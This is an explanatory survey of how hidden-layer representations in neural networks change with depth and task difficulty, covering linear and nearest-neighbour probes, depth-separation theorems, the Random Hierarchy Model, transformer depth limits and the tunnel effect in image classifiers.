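# How the hidden layers of neural networks change with depth and task difficulty, and what interpretability methods can show about them

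## Layers, representations and what makes a task hard

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It does this in stages called layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the previous layer and computes a new list, and the last list is the output. Engineers choose the number and type of layers, and an automatic training procedure sets the adjustable numbers, so nobody decides what the intermediate lists represent. Interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent. Much of their work examines how these lists change from the first layer to the last, whether a network with more layers does something new with them or only more of the same, and whether a hard problem uses more of the layers than an easy one.

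### From a unit to a hidden representation

The smallest part of a network is the unit, or neuron. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024), a standard textbook, describes how a unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function. The result is the unit's activation. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a bias of 0.5 and inputs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the total is 0.87. Perhaps the most common non-linear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. With ReLU, the activation in this example is also 0.87.

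A layer is a row of units that all receive the same inputs, each with weights of its own. If x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights, b the list of biases and g the non-linear function, the layer computes

h = g(Wx + b)

and h is its hidden representation: the list of activations that one layer produces for a given input. "Hidden" only means that the layer lies between input and output. The training data fix what the output should be and leave h open. It helps to picture h as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. Each layer then moves every input to a new place, and most of the methods in this field measure how the points lie after the move.

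The logical function XOR ("exclusive or") shows why hidden layers are useful. XOR is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot compute it. Such a unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, so a straight line through the plane of inputs separates its 1s from its 0s. To output 0 for (0,0), the unit needs b to be zero or less. To output 1 for (0,1) and (1,0), it needs w₂ + b and w₁ + b to be positive, which makes their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, positive too. Since b is not positive, subtracting it once leaves w₁ + w₂ + b still above zero. That is the total for (1,1), so the unit outputs 1 where XOR is 0.

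Two hidden units remove the obstacle. Jurafsky and Martin use h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with the output h₁ − 2h₂:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Hidden representation (h₁, h₂) | Output h₁ − 2h₂ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The hidden layer maps the two inputs that need the answer 1 to the same point, (1,0), and a straight line can now separate that point from the other two. However, later layers cannot distinguish (0,1) from (1,0). The ReLU is essential because without it the output would be (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which simplifies to 2 − x₁ − x₂ and has the same limits as any other linear function of the inputs.

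A person chose these weights. Finding them automatically was harder. The chapter *Learning Internal Representations*, an early text on training hidden units, notes that a simple rule was guaranteed to work for every problem solvable without hidden units, but that no equally powerful rule existed for networks with them. Today's networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This works very often, but without that guarantee.

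### How four kinds of network pass representations on

In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), every unit takes all the activations of the previous layer as input. Each layer's activations replace those of the layer before, so if layer 3 drops a piece of information, layer 4 cannot recover it.

Convolutional networks, built for images, restrict what each unit receives. *Complexity of Representations in Deep Learning* (Ho, 2022) trains a small, classic example, LeNet-5, on images of handwritten digits measuring 32 by 32 pixels. LeNet-5's first layer slides six grids of 5 by 5 weights across the image, and each grid produces a map of how strongly its pattern occurs at each place. A pooling layer then shrinks the maps by averaging neighbouring values. Two more convolutions follow, with another pooling step between them, and two ordinary layers reduce the result to ten scores, one per digit. A unit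 in the first layer can respond only to a patch of 25 pixels, while a unit in the third convolution draws on the whole image. So part of the difference between early and late layers in such a network comes from its design, which would constrain training on any task.

Each layer of a residual network, or ResNet, adds to the representation, whereas layers in the designs above replace it. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, write one residual layer as x ↦ x + r(x), where r(x) is a correction that the layer computes and adds to its input x. If r(x) is close to zero, the representation passes through almost unchanged. The number in a name such as ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 counts layers. The representation changes shape at three places in ResNet-50, where the maps shrink and their number grows, so comparing layers across those places is less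 direct.

Transformers, the design behind current language models, keep one shape from start to finish. The model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Each layer then makes two additions to the vector at every position. The attention part brings in information from other positions, in a language model only from earlier ones, and the MLP part works on each position separately. In the simplified form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives, with r for the vector, ℓ for the layer and t for the position:

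rₗ₊₁(t) = rₗ(t) + Attnₗ(t) + MLPₗ(t)

The residual stream is the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Later researchers credit this view to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The formula leaves out, among other things, the normalisation steps that rescale the vector. After the last layer, an output step converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

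Because each layer's output is added to its input, what layer 2 adds can affect layer 20 directly, whether or not the layers between use it, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) points out. This matters for any study of single layers. In transformers that theorists construct by hand, according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), each layer typically fills slots that were still zero, so every later layer can access every earlier result. Trained networks need not keep their results separate in this way.

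To compare networks with different numbers of layers, researchers often use relative depth, a layer's position divided by the total number of layers. Layer 6 of 12 and layer 24 of 48 both have a relative depth of 0.5. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) plot language models of several sizes on this scale in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. If a longer network spreads the same process over more layers, layers at equal relative depths should match. If it instead repeats the shorter network's early layers and adds new ones on top, layer 6 should match layer 6, and relative depth will pair the wrong layers.

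### Reading a layer

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on one layer's frozen activations to test what can be read from them. For layer k, Alain and Bengio fit softmax(Whₖ + b), where softmax turns scores into probabilities, and train only the probe's own W and b. This leaves the network unchanged, so they compare probes to thermometers placed at many points. Probes usually do better on later layers, even though each layer can only preserve or lose the information about the label that it receives. This happens because a probe measures how easily a linear classifier can use the information, and much of what a network does is rearrange that information into a more usable form. When a layer has millions of activations, as the first layers of some image networks do, a probe can memorise the training set, so Alain and Bengio first reduce the number of activations.

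A nearest-neighbour probe labels an input using the labels of the training inputs whose activations in a given layer are closest to its own. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) takes a vote among the 30 closest. The probe has no weights to train, and it tests whether inputs of one class are clustered together rather than whether they lie on one side of a flat boundary.

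A linear probe and a nearest-neighbour probe give different results on the XOR network's hidden layer. The linear probe gets at most three of the four points right on the raw inputs and all four on the hidden layer. The nearest-neighbour probe gives each point the label of the closest of the other three. It gets every point wrong on the raw inputs, because the closest points always belong to the other class. On the hidden layer it gets the two points merged at (1,0) right, but it gets (0,0) and (2,1) wrong because both are closest to (1,0). Two studies that use different probes to find the layer where the answer is present can therefore report different layers without either being mistaken.

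Both probes are only observational, and researchers dispute how much a successful one proves. A causal intervention tests whether the network uses the information a probe can read, by changing or removing part of the computation and measuring the effect on later layers or on the output. In the XOR network, for example, setting h₂ to zero changes the output for (1,1) from 0 to 2 and leaves the other three outputs unchanged.

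### The datasets

Studies of image classifiers return again and again to a handful of collections, listed here roughly from easy to hard:

| Dataset | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | items of clothing | 10 |
| SVHN | house numbers photographed from the street | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs of animals and vehicles | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | small colour photographs of many kinds of object | 100 |
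| ImageNet | larger photographs | 1,000 in the usual version |

The number of classes only partly explains why CIFAR-100 is so much harder than MNIST. Ho also cites its greater variety of shapes and its scarcity of examples. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, or about 500 per class, while MNIST has 60,000, or about 6,000 per digit.

The four middle rows follow the order Baldock and colleagues found when they ranked the datasets by average prediction depth. Prediction depth is the earliest layer from which all later nearest-neighbour probes agree with the network's final answer. They say the order fits intuition, and it mostly does. But a ranking based on prediction depth cannot independently prove that harder datasets take more layers. That requires a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the layers, such as the accuracy good networks reach. By that measure, SVHN tends to be easier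 than Fashion-MNIST.

### Three meanings of "harder"

Dataset difficulty is how hard a whole task is, judged by measures such as attainable accuracy or number of classes. Ho measures it by the share of images whose nearest neighbour belongs to a different class, and reports that in earlier work this share was the best predictor of classifier performance among 22 candidate measures.

Example difficulty is how hard one input is for a network or family of networks. Baldock and colleagues distinguish several ways to score it: how often networks get the example right when it was left out of their training, how late in training they settle on its label, and how deep in the trained network the prediction forms. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) adds a score based on an example's neighbours in the data, alongside one based on the model's layers.

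Step count is the number of operations that must be done one after another to solve a problem. For example, to name the capital of the country Lyon is in, you must identify the country before you can look up its capital. Of the three meanings, step count is the most directly linked to depth, because a layer does all its work at once and anything that depends on the result must be computed in a later layer.

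An easy dataset can contain very hard examples, and a harder dataset can contain easy ones, so the difficulty of a dataset differs from the difficulty of an example, though the two are easily confused. In the ResNet-18 networks that Baldock and colleagues studied, a nearest-neighbour comparison of raw pixels already gave the network's final prediction for some typical clocks in CIFAR-100. SVHN is the easier dataset, but for some of its mislabelled or confusing images of the digit 8, the prediction settled only at the last stage.

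An example can also become harder without requiring more reasoning steps. If a clear photograph of an 8 is relabeled as a 3, no chain of reasoning leads from the image to its new label. The example is hard because the network has to store it as an exception.

The parity problem is the clearest case of a difficult dataset whose labels take few steps to compute. It has d inputs, each +1 or −1, and the label says whether the number of −1s in some fixed subset is odd or even. (XOR is parity with two inputs.) In the lecture notes *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*, Theodosis shows that a single hidden layer can compute parity. Four ReLU units can output a 1 when the count of −1s equals some number k and a 0 at every other whole number. Adding the outputs of one such group for each odd k gives the label, with at most 4d units in total. The steps are counting, comparing and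 adding, regardless of the number of inputs.

But gradient descent fails on it. If the subset has more than one member, no linear function of the inputs correlates with the label, so training cannot start by learning a linear approximation. Averaged over all possible subsets, the part of the gradient that carries information about the right one is exponentially small in d, and training needs exponentially many steps. The data does contain enough information, since solving a system of linear equations recovers the subset from about 2d examples. A network can therefore fail to learn a task that requires only a shallow computation, and the failure by itself is little evidence of how many layers the solution needs.

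### Three expectations about depth

The oldest expectation is that layers build increasingly abstract features, and that hard tasks need more layers. In an image network, edge detectors would come first and units that respond to whole heads much later. Theodosis reports this sequence from published inspections of one vision model. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) adds that depth helps learning when each layer brings out a new simple signal, visible in the representation built so far, a condition that parity violates. Liu and colleagues call this use of depth compositional assembly and derive two signs of it. The representations of simple inputs should stop changing after a few layers, while those of complex inputs continue to change. Networks of different depths should also have similar early layers, with the deeper network adding something new at the end.

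Another view is that the layers refine one answer in small steps. The formula x + r(x) suggests this, but Alain and Bengio leave open whether successive ResNet layers repeat much the same operation or change the representation more fundamentally. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) derives a network, ReduNet, in which each layer is one round of an iterative procedure that moves the classes further apart. If trained networks work like this, a deeper network should take smaller steps, and if the representation changes smoothly with depth, neighbouring layers should move it in similar directions.

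The remaining expectation is that layers beyond a certain number are surplus. ReduNet is a clear example. On a toy problem with clusters of points in three dimensions, it stays stable with thousands of layers, but a couple of hundred are enough, and one can stop adding layers once the gains become small. In an ordinary network, the obvious test is to remove a layer and see whether the output changes. But this test can make useful layers look surplus if the network does what Liu and colleagues call ensemble averaging, where many similar layers each contribute a rough estimate and their errors partly cancel. Removing any one of these layers would then barely change the output, while removing half of them would make the answer noticeably worse.

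## What theory says depth is for

Mathematics can establish what extra layers make possible and what a network would need to do without them, but it cannot alone decide which of these expectations fits a trained network. In principle a network needs very few layers. Cybenko proved in 1989 that a single hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. Theories of depth therefore concern how many units or training examples a network needs, or how long an input it can handle.

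### Folding a line

The standard example uses the tent map, a function on the numbers from 0 to 1 that rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and then falls back to 0:

t(x) = 2relu(x) − 4relu(x − 1/2)

Two ReLU units are enough to compute the tent map. The XOR network above is an example, since its output is the tent map applied to (x₁ + x₂)/2.

The tent map folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half, because x and 1 − x end at the same value, and stretches the folded half back to full length. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, applies the map k times in a row. Starting from 0.3, four rounds give 0.6, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8. Each round doubles the number of straight pieces in the graph, because a piece that ran from 0 to 1 now runs up to 1 and down again. After k rounds the graph is a zigzag with 2^k pieces, and the network that computes it uses about 2k units,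 two for each fold.

A single hidden layer can only add its units together. Each ReLU unit has one bend in its graph, so a weighted sum of m units has at most m bends and m + 1 straight pieces. A zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces therefore needs at least 1,023 units in a single hidden layer, but ten layers of two units can produce it with 20 units in total.

The same arithmetic applies to intermediate depths. A layer of 32 units can make five folds at once, so two such layers can make ten.

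| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Units in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 32 | 64 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 |

At this size, adding the second layer accounts for nearly all of the reduction in units, and going from five layers to ten doesn't reduce the number further. But if the depth stays fixed, the number of units still grows exponentially with the number of folds. For 50 folds, a network built this way needs about 67 million units with two layers and 100 units with fifty.

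Telgarsky uses the number of pieces in a function to put a lower bound on its classification error. He places n = 2^k evenly spaced points on the line and labels them alternately 0 and 1. The k-fold tent map classifies every point correctly. A function with p pieces can change direction at most p − 1 times, and it misclassifies at least a fraction (n − 4p)/(3n) of the points. For k = 10, a network with one hidden layer of 127 units misclassifies at least a sixth of the 1,024 points.

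*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) proves the general version. For every k, there is a network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units whose output differs by at least 1/64 on average from that of any ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a sharper form, in which the deep network's depth grows with the square of the shallow one's and the average difference is at least 1/32. In both versions, adding layers multiplies the number of linear pieces in the network's function, rather than just adding to it as extra units do.

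These functions are unusually steep, though. The k-fold tent map has a slope of 2^k, so at k = 10 a shift of a thousandth in the input can take the output from 0 to 1. The label of a photograph rarely changes with so small a shift. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) also points out that when the theorem covers inputs with many coordinates, the function depends on just one of them. Eldan and Shamir avoid the steepness in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015) by using functions of many inputs whose slope grows only moderately with the number of inputs. They show that a network with two layers can need exponentially more units than one with three.

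Nobody has proved that well-behaved functions require great depth, and doing so looks very hard. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) considers "benign" functions, roughly those that are not too steep and that a computer can evaluate efficiently. A proof that six-layer networks of reasonable size cannot approximate a particular benign function would also establish a limit on Boolean circuits that mathematicians have reason to think their usual methods cannot prove. The tent map avoids this obstacle because its input varies continuously, and *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (2020) notes that the same approach is impossible when the inputs are 0s and 1s.

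Telgarsky also chose the weights by hand, so the result doesn't show whether training would find them. The advantage is limited to special patterns. He proved that if a large enough set of points (on the order of k⁹) has random labels, the deep networks misclassify at least a quarter of the points for almost every labelling. Depth helps with the zigzag because the pattern repeats one simple operation. Whether it helps in practice depends on whether real tasks have comparable structure.

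### Data built in levels

One possible purpose of depth is to handle hierarchical structure in data. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023) gives the example of a dog, which has a head and limbs; the head has eyes, a nose and a mouth, and these consist of textures and edges. Each part can take many forms and still be the same part. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces an artificial task with this structure, the Random Hierarchy Model.

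To generate one example, a program picks one of n_c class labels. The label has m production rules, each of which replaces it with a different string of s symbols, and the program applies one at random. It then rewrites each symbol in the string the same way, using that symbol's own m rules, and continues for L levels in total. The final string, with d = s^L symbols, is the input, and the network has to recover the label from it. The researchers draw the rules at random once per task and then keep them fixed. They also ensure that no two symbols can produce the same string, so the label is never ambiguous.

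Strings that come from the same higher-level symbol are synonyms. If the rules turn E into either AB or CB, then AB and CB are synonyms, and swapping one for the other where E produced it never changes the label. A network that recognised all synonyms could replace each string with its parent symbol. This would shorten the input from s^L symbols to s^(L−1), and after L rounds only the label would be left.

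Suppose there are eight classes, eight symbols at each level, eight rules per symbol, strings of two symbols and three levels. An input then has eight symbols. Generating it takes seven choices of rule: one for the label, two at the next level and four at the last. The number of different examples is

P_max = n_c · m^((d−1)/(s−1))

which comes to 8 × 8⁷, or 16,777,216. When Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks on tasks of this kind, deep ones needed only about

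P* ≃ n_c · m^L

examples, which is 8 × 8³ = 4,096 here. A fourth level would raise P* to 32,768 and P_max to about 281 trillion.

P* is the training-set size at which the test error falls below a tenth of the error from guessing. The formula held for convolutional networks with L + 1 layers, and multilayer perceptrons with more than L layers gave similar results. Networks with a single hidden layer needed a sizeable fraction of all possible examples, even though they only had to reach 70 per cent of the guessing error. Those measurements cover only two levels and strings of two symbols, so the claim that a shallow network would need millions of examples in the three-level case is an extrapolation.

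They then replaced the strings at one level with random synonyms and measured how far each hidden layer's representation moved. They divided this by the distance between the representations of two unrelated inputs, using averages of squared distances for both. A ratio near 1 means that swapping synonyms changes the representation as much as swapping the whole input, and a ratio of 0 means that the layer is insensitive to synonyms. In a four-layer network trained on the three-level task, layers 2 and up became insensitive to swaps at the lowest level, layers 3 and up to swaps at the next level, and layer 4 to swaps at the top. These changes all occurred at about the same training-set size, P*, where the test error also dropped.

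The explanation is that synonyms can be identified by how the training examples containing them divide among the classes. For example, one can count how many of the examples that begin with the string AB belong to each class. The true proportions are identical for two synonyms, because the label influences the string only through the symbol above it. They differ slightly for strings that are not synonyms, since random rules make some symbols more common under some labels than others. A network can use this difference only if it is larger than the chance variation in the counts.

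With v for the number of symbols per level and P for the number of training examples, Cagnetta and colleagues estimate the two quantities, relative to the average, as

difference ≈ (m^L / (m·v))^(−1/2)

chance variation ≈ (P / (n_c·m·v))^(−1/2)

Chance variation equals the difference between strings that are not synonyms when P = n_c · m^L, which is P*. In the three-level example with 4,096 training examples, a given string appears at a given position with a given label about eight times. Chance variation in a count of eight is about 35 per cent, as is the difference between strings that are not synonyms. With only 512 examples, the count would be about one, and chance variation would obscure the difference.

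In a simplified network that receives only one string of the input, the first step of gradient descent changes the response to each string by an amount that depends only on that string's counts in each class. With enough data, synonyms have nearly equal counts, so they produce nearly equal activations. The hidden layer therefore becomes insensitive to swapped synonyms at the same sample size where the task becomes learnable.

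Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved part of this in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*. They train a convolutional network one layer at a time, starting at the input, and show that m^L examples are enough, up to smaller factors. In their analysis, the difference between strings that are not synonyms is smallest at the lowest level and grows towards the label. This may be why the ordinary networks learned all levels together, since enough data for the lowest and hardest level is more than enough for the rest. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially more examples still rests on experiments and heuristic arguments.

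Two further experiments by Cagnetta and colleagues show that this result holds only under certain conditions. When they chose rules that make every string equally common in every class, deep networks did little better than guessing, even when trained on over 90 per cent of all possible examples. The parity problem is a special case of this. Deep networks also lost their advantage under "lazy" training, in which the hidden layers barely change from their random starting point. A deep network therefore needs more than hierarchical data and enough layers to match the hierarchy. The labels must also provide some information about the lowest level, and training must change the hidden layers.

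It is less clear how much of this carries over to photographs. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that with ten classes, three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per feature, CIFAR-10 should take about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But they guessed the number of levels and synonyms, and a range that wide could easily match by chance. The model does define compositional assembly precisely, and this assembly demonstrably happens on data that people built to have exactly L levels.

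### How many steps fit into one pass

In a transformer, depth also limits how many operations can follow one another. Dependent operations need successive layers, and attention offers no way round this, because it can bring in only what earlier layers have computed. The longest chain of such operations in one pass is therefore proportional to the number of layers, however long the text is. (A model that writes out its reasoning as text, known as chain of thought, gets a further pass for every token it writes.)

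Complexity theorists describe the limit with TC⁰, the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of constant depth and reasonable size whose gates can check whether enough of their inputs are 1. Transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in this class. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) study two problems that lie outside it if some standard but unproved conjectures hold. One is recognising regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check in a single reading, though the limit applies only to the harder ones. The other is graph connectivity, deciding whether a path leads from one point in a graph to another.

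Both problems become solvable if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length n. Suppose the task is to find the combined effect of eight successive shuffles of a few cards. Combining them one at a time takes seven steps. But a model can combine shuffles 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8 in parallel, then combine the four results in pairs, then combine the last two. That takes three rounds, and a thousand shuffles take ten. Finding paths works in a similar way. Once the model has computed which points are connected by at most four links, it can find all connections of up to eight links by checking whether two of those paths meet at a middle point.

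A problem whose obvious solution takes a thousand steps may need only ten rounds of dependent operations, so counting those steps can greatly overstate how many layers a transformer needs.

For regular languages, Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, so a model with d layers can handle any string of up to 2^((d−9)/4) + 1 symbols. That is 54 symbols for 32 layers and about 220,000 for 80. For connectivity, their construction handles up to 2^((d−20)/2) points, or 64 points for 32 layers. Suitable weights are guaranteed to exist up to these sizes, and a better construction might go further. The connectivity construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space for n points, or 262,144 tokens for 64 points. With 80 layers the formula allows about a billion points, but no computer could hold the blank tokens.

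Adding width or chain-of-thought steps is less efficient than adding depth for these problems. Under the same conjectures, a fixed-depth model's width must grow faster than any polynomial in n to solve them. A transformer that takes only logarithmically many chain-of-thought steps remains within TC⁰. Under another standard conjecture, even logarithmic depth is not enough for some problems that are easy for ordinary computers, such as computing the output of an arbitrary Boolean circuit.

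Merrill and Sabharwal also tested whether training finds such solutions. The task used the 60 even permutations of five objects, and the model had to give the combined effect of all permutations so far at every position. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences. For each depth they took the best of several runs and recorded the furthest position at which accuracy was still at least 95 per cent. The results lie close to the line

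d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

According to this fit, a 6-layer model reaches about 23 positions and a 24-layer model about 310. Widening a 6-layer model from 128 to 1,024 dimensions extends its reach only from about 9 positions to about 30.

So doubling the length takes about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 that the theoretical construction needs, and Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that the networks learned something comparable but slightly less efficient. This comparison covers only the slope of the line. At 24 layers, their construction is guaranteed to work for only 14 positions. The trained networks handled far more, so they cannot be using that exact construction. The experiment is good evidence that the depth this task needs grows logarithmically with its length, but Merrill and Sabharwal did not examine what the individual layers compute.

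### From possible computations to real ones

These theorems leave open whether a trained network makes good use of its layers. An 80-layer transformer has enough layers for long chains of dependent steps, but it could instead use most of them to make small, similar corrections to one estimate, as in ensemble averaging. To find out how trained networks use their layers, researchers have looked inside a small transformer that moves up a tree layer by layer, and have measured how much large language models depend on each layer.

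An intermediate result can be useful without meaning anything to a person. After five folds of the tent map, 32 different inputs share the hidden value 0.8. That value has an exact role in the computation but matches no everyday concept. Even in the Random Hierarchy Model, where the data contain real intermediate symbols, each layer that Ren and colleagues train learns roughly how likely every label is, given a string, rather than the symbols themselves. These probabilities can stand in for a symbol because synonyms share them.

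Whether single units are readable can depend on details that theories of depth leave out. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, trained wide networks to sort inputs into three classes and changed only the non-linear function and some related settings. With ReLU, three units out of 500 responded to one class each, and the rest carried almost no information about the task. With an S-shaped function, large groups of units responded to the same combinations of classes. With no non-linearity, every unit responded to every class to a different degree. Yet the similarities between inputs, computed over the whole layer, looked much the same in all three cases. Rotating the axes of the activation space would preserve those similarities but hide the patterns in single units. These patterns seem to depend on a form of regularisation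 (a penalty on large weights) that gets stronger as the training set grows. This is uncommon in practice, so the patterns may be less clear in networks trained in the usual way.

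## Image classifiers: at which layer the answer can be read

Image classifiers suit the study of depth because the task has a definite answer that researchers can look for at every layer. Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011), in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, tested how well simple classifiers could solve a task from each layer's representation and found that they did better with later layers. Alain and Bengio, using linear probes, also found that the classes became easier to separate with every layer.

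A steady rise is compatible with all three expectations about depth. Features that build on one another would produce it, and so would repeated small corrections to one estimate. A network with surplus layers could also show it, if the rise is steep at first and then so slight that the last layers hardly matter. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know where the rise levels off and whether that point moves when the network gets deeper or the problem gets harder. Some researchers have studied this by comparing whole networks and datasets, and others by comparing single inputs within one network.

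### Extractor and tunnel

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, compared MLPs with 1,024 units per layer, ResNets, and VGG networks, which are convolutional networks without a ResNet's additive connections. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, a ten-class dataset that combines the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 with 210,000 downsized images from ImageNet.

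After training, they froze each network, fitted a linear probe to every layer, and looked for the first layer whose probe reached 95 per cent of the network's own final accuracy. If a network classifies 90 per cent of images correctly, for example, the probe has to reach 85.5 per cent. They call the layers up to about this point the extractor, because these layers make the classes linearly separable. They call the later layers the tunnel, which mostly compresses the extractor's output. They repeated the search with a threshold of 98 per cent.

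| Network | Dataset | First layer at 95% of final accuracy | First layer at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

In the MLP, the nine layers after layer 4 contribute at most 5% of the final accuracy. The border is equally clear in VGG-19, where both thresholds give the same layer. It is much less clear in ResNet-34. On CIFAR-10, the stricter threshold moves the border from layer 20 to layer 29 because accuracy keeps rising slowly over those nine layers. Whether they belong to the tunnel depends on how much improvement is considered negligible. The additive connections explain only a little of the extractor's length. When Masarczyk and colleagues removed them, accuracy levelled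 off just two layers earlier.

### What lengthens the extractor

Extra depth didn't lengthen the extractor in the MLPs. Masarczyk and colleagues trained versions with 6, 8, 10 and 12 layers on CIFAR-10, and the tunnel began at layer 4 in all of them. Similarly, VGG-16 and VGG-19 both reached the 95 per cent threshold at layer 7. Relative depth can therefore mislead, because layer 4 is two thirds of the way through the shortest MLP but only one third of the way through the longest.

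In ResNets, by contrast, going from 18 to 34 layers moved the threshold from layer 13 to layer 20, so about 7 of the 16 additional layers became part of the extractor. We would expect this if ResNet layers make smaller corrections when there are more of them, but two networks are too few to establish that.

Width had a small effect. At a quarter of the usual width, the VGG networks needed 8 layers instead of 7, and ResNet-18 needed 15 instead of 13. Doubling the usual width did not reduce the number of layers needed, and in ResNet-34 it raised it from 20 to 24.

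Masarczyk and colleagues also conclude that the length of the extractor depends on the complexity of the task. Their main evidence is that ResNet-34 needs nine more layers for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10. But CIFAR-100 has more classes, finer distinctions and fewer images per class, so it is unclear which of these matters. CINIC-10 helps to separate them because it has as many classes as CIFAR-10 but more images. VGG-19 reaches the threshold at the same layer on both, and ResNet-34 reaches it three layers earlier on CINIC-10, even though one would expect CINIC-10 to be harder because it serves as a bridge between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

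This suggests that the number of classes is what counts. Masarczyk and colleagues tested the idea by training on only some of each dataset's classes, keeping the number of training steps the same:

| Network | Dataset | 30% of classes | 50% of classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 19 | 19 | 21 |
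| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 30 | 30 | 31 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 9 | 9 | 17 |

Adding classes never shortened the extractor, but most of the changes were only one or two layers, and repeated measurements of the same setting differed by as much. For example, with all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, VGG-19 reached the threshold at layer 8 in the main experiment and layer 9 in this one, while ResNet-34 reached it at layer 29 in the main experiment and layer 31 in this one. The only large change was on CINIC-10, where ResNet-34 reached the threshold at layer 9 with five classes and layer 17 with ten.

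The number of classes also doesn't fully explain the layer at which the answer can be read. In ResNet-34, this is layer 21 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, layer 30 for thirty classes of CIFAR-100, and layer 31 for all 100. The last 70 classes may add only one layer because hardly any layers are left by then. The classes of CIFAR-100 may also be harder to tell apart than those of CIFAR-10, however many are used.

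Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026), in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, found a different order of datasets with another way of locating the border. They wanted to find it while the network is still learning, when nobody knows its final accuracy. After each pass through the training data, they calculate for every layer

(variance within classes) / (variance between classes)

which is the spread of images around the average of their class, divided by the spread of the class averages. If the ratio is higher than after the first pass, they count the layer as part of the extractor. If it is lower, they count the layer as part of the tail that sorts images into classes. The table gives the average position of the border, which for ResNets is a count of blocks, each with two convolutional layers.

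| Network | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 10 layers | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| MLP, 12 layers | 5.0 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| VGG-11 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| VGG-16 | 10.4 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| ResNet-10 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 8.0 |

Some of these results agree with the linear probes. The border never comes earlier on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and adding two layers to the MLPs barely moves it. On CIFAR-10, both methods put the border in VGG-16 at layer 7. But in five of the six networks, the border comes later on Fashion-MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Neither difficulty nor the number of classes predicts this, because Fashion-MNIST is easier and both datasets have ten classes.

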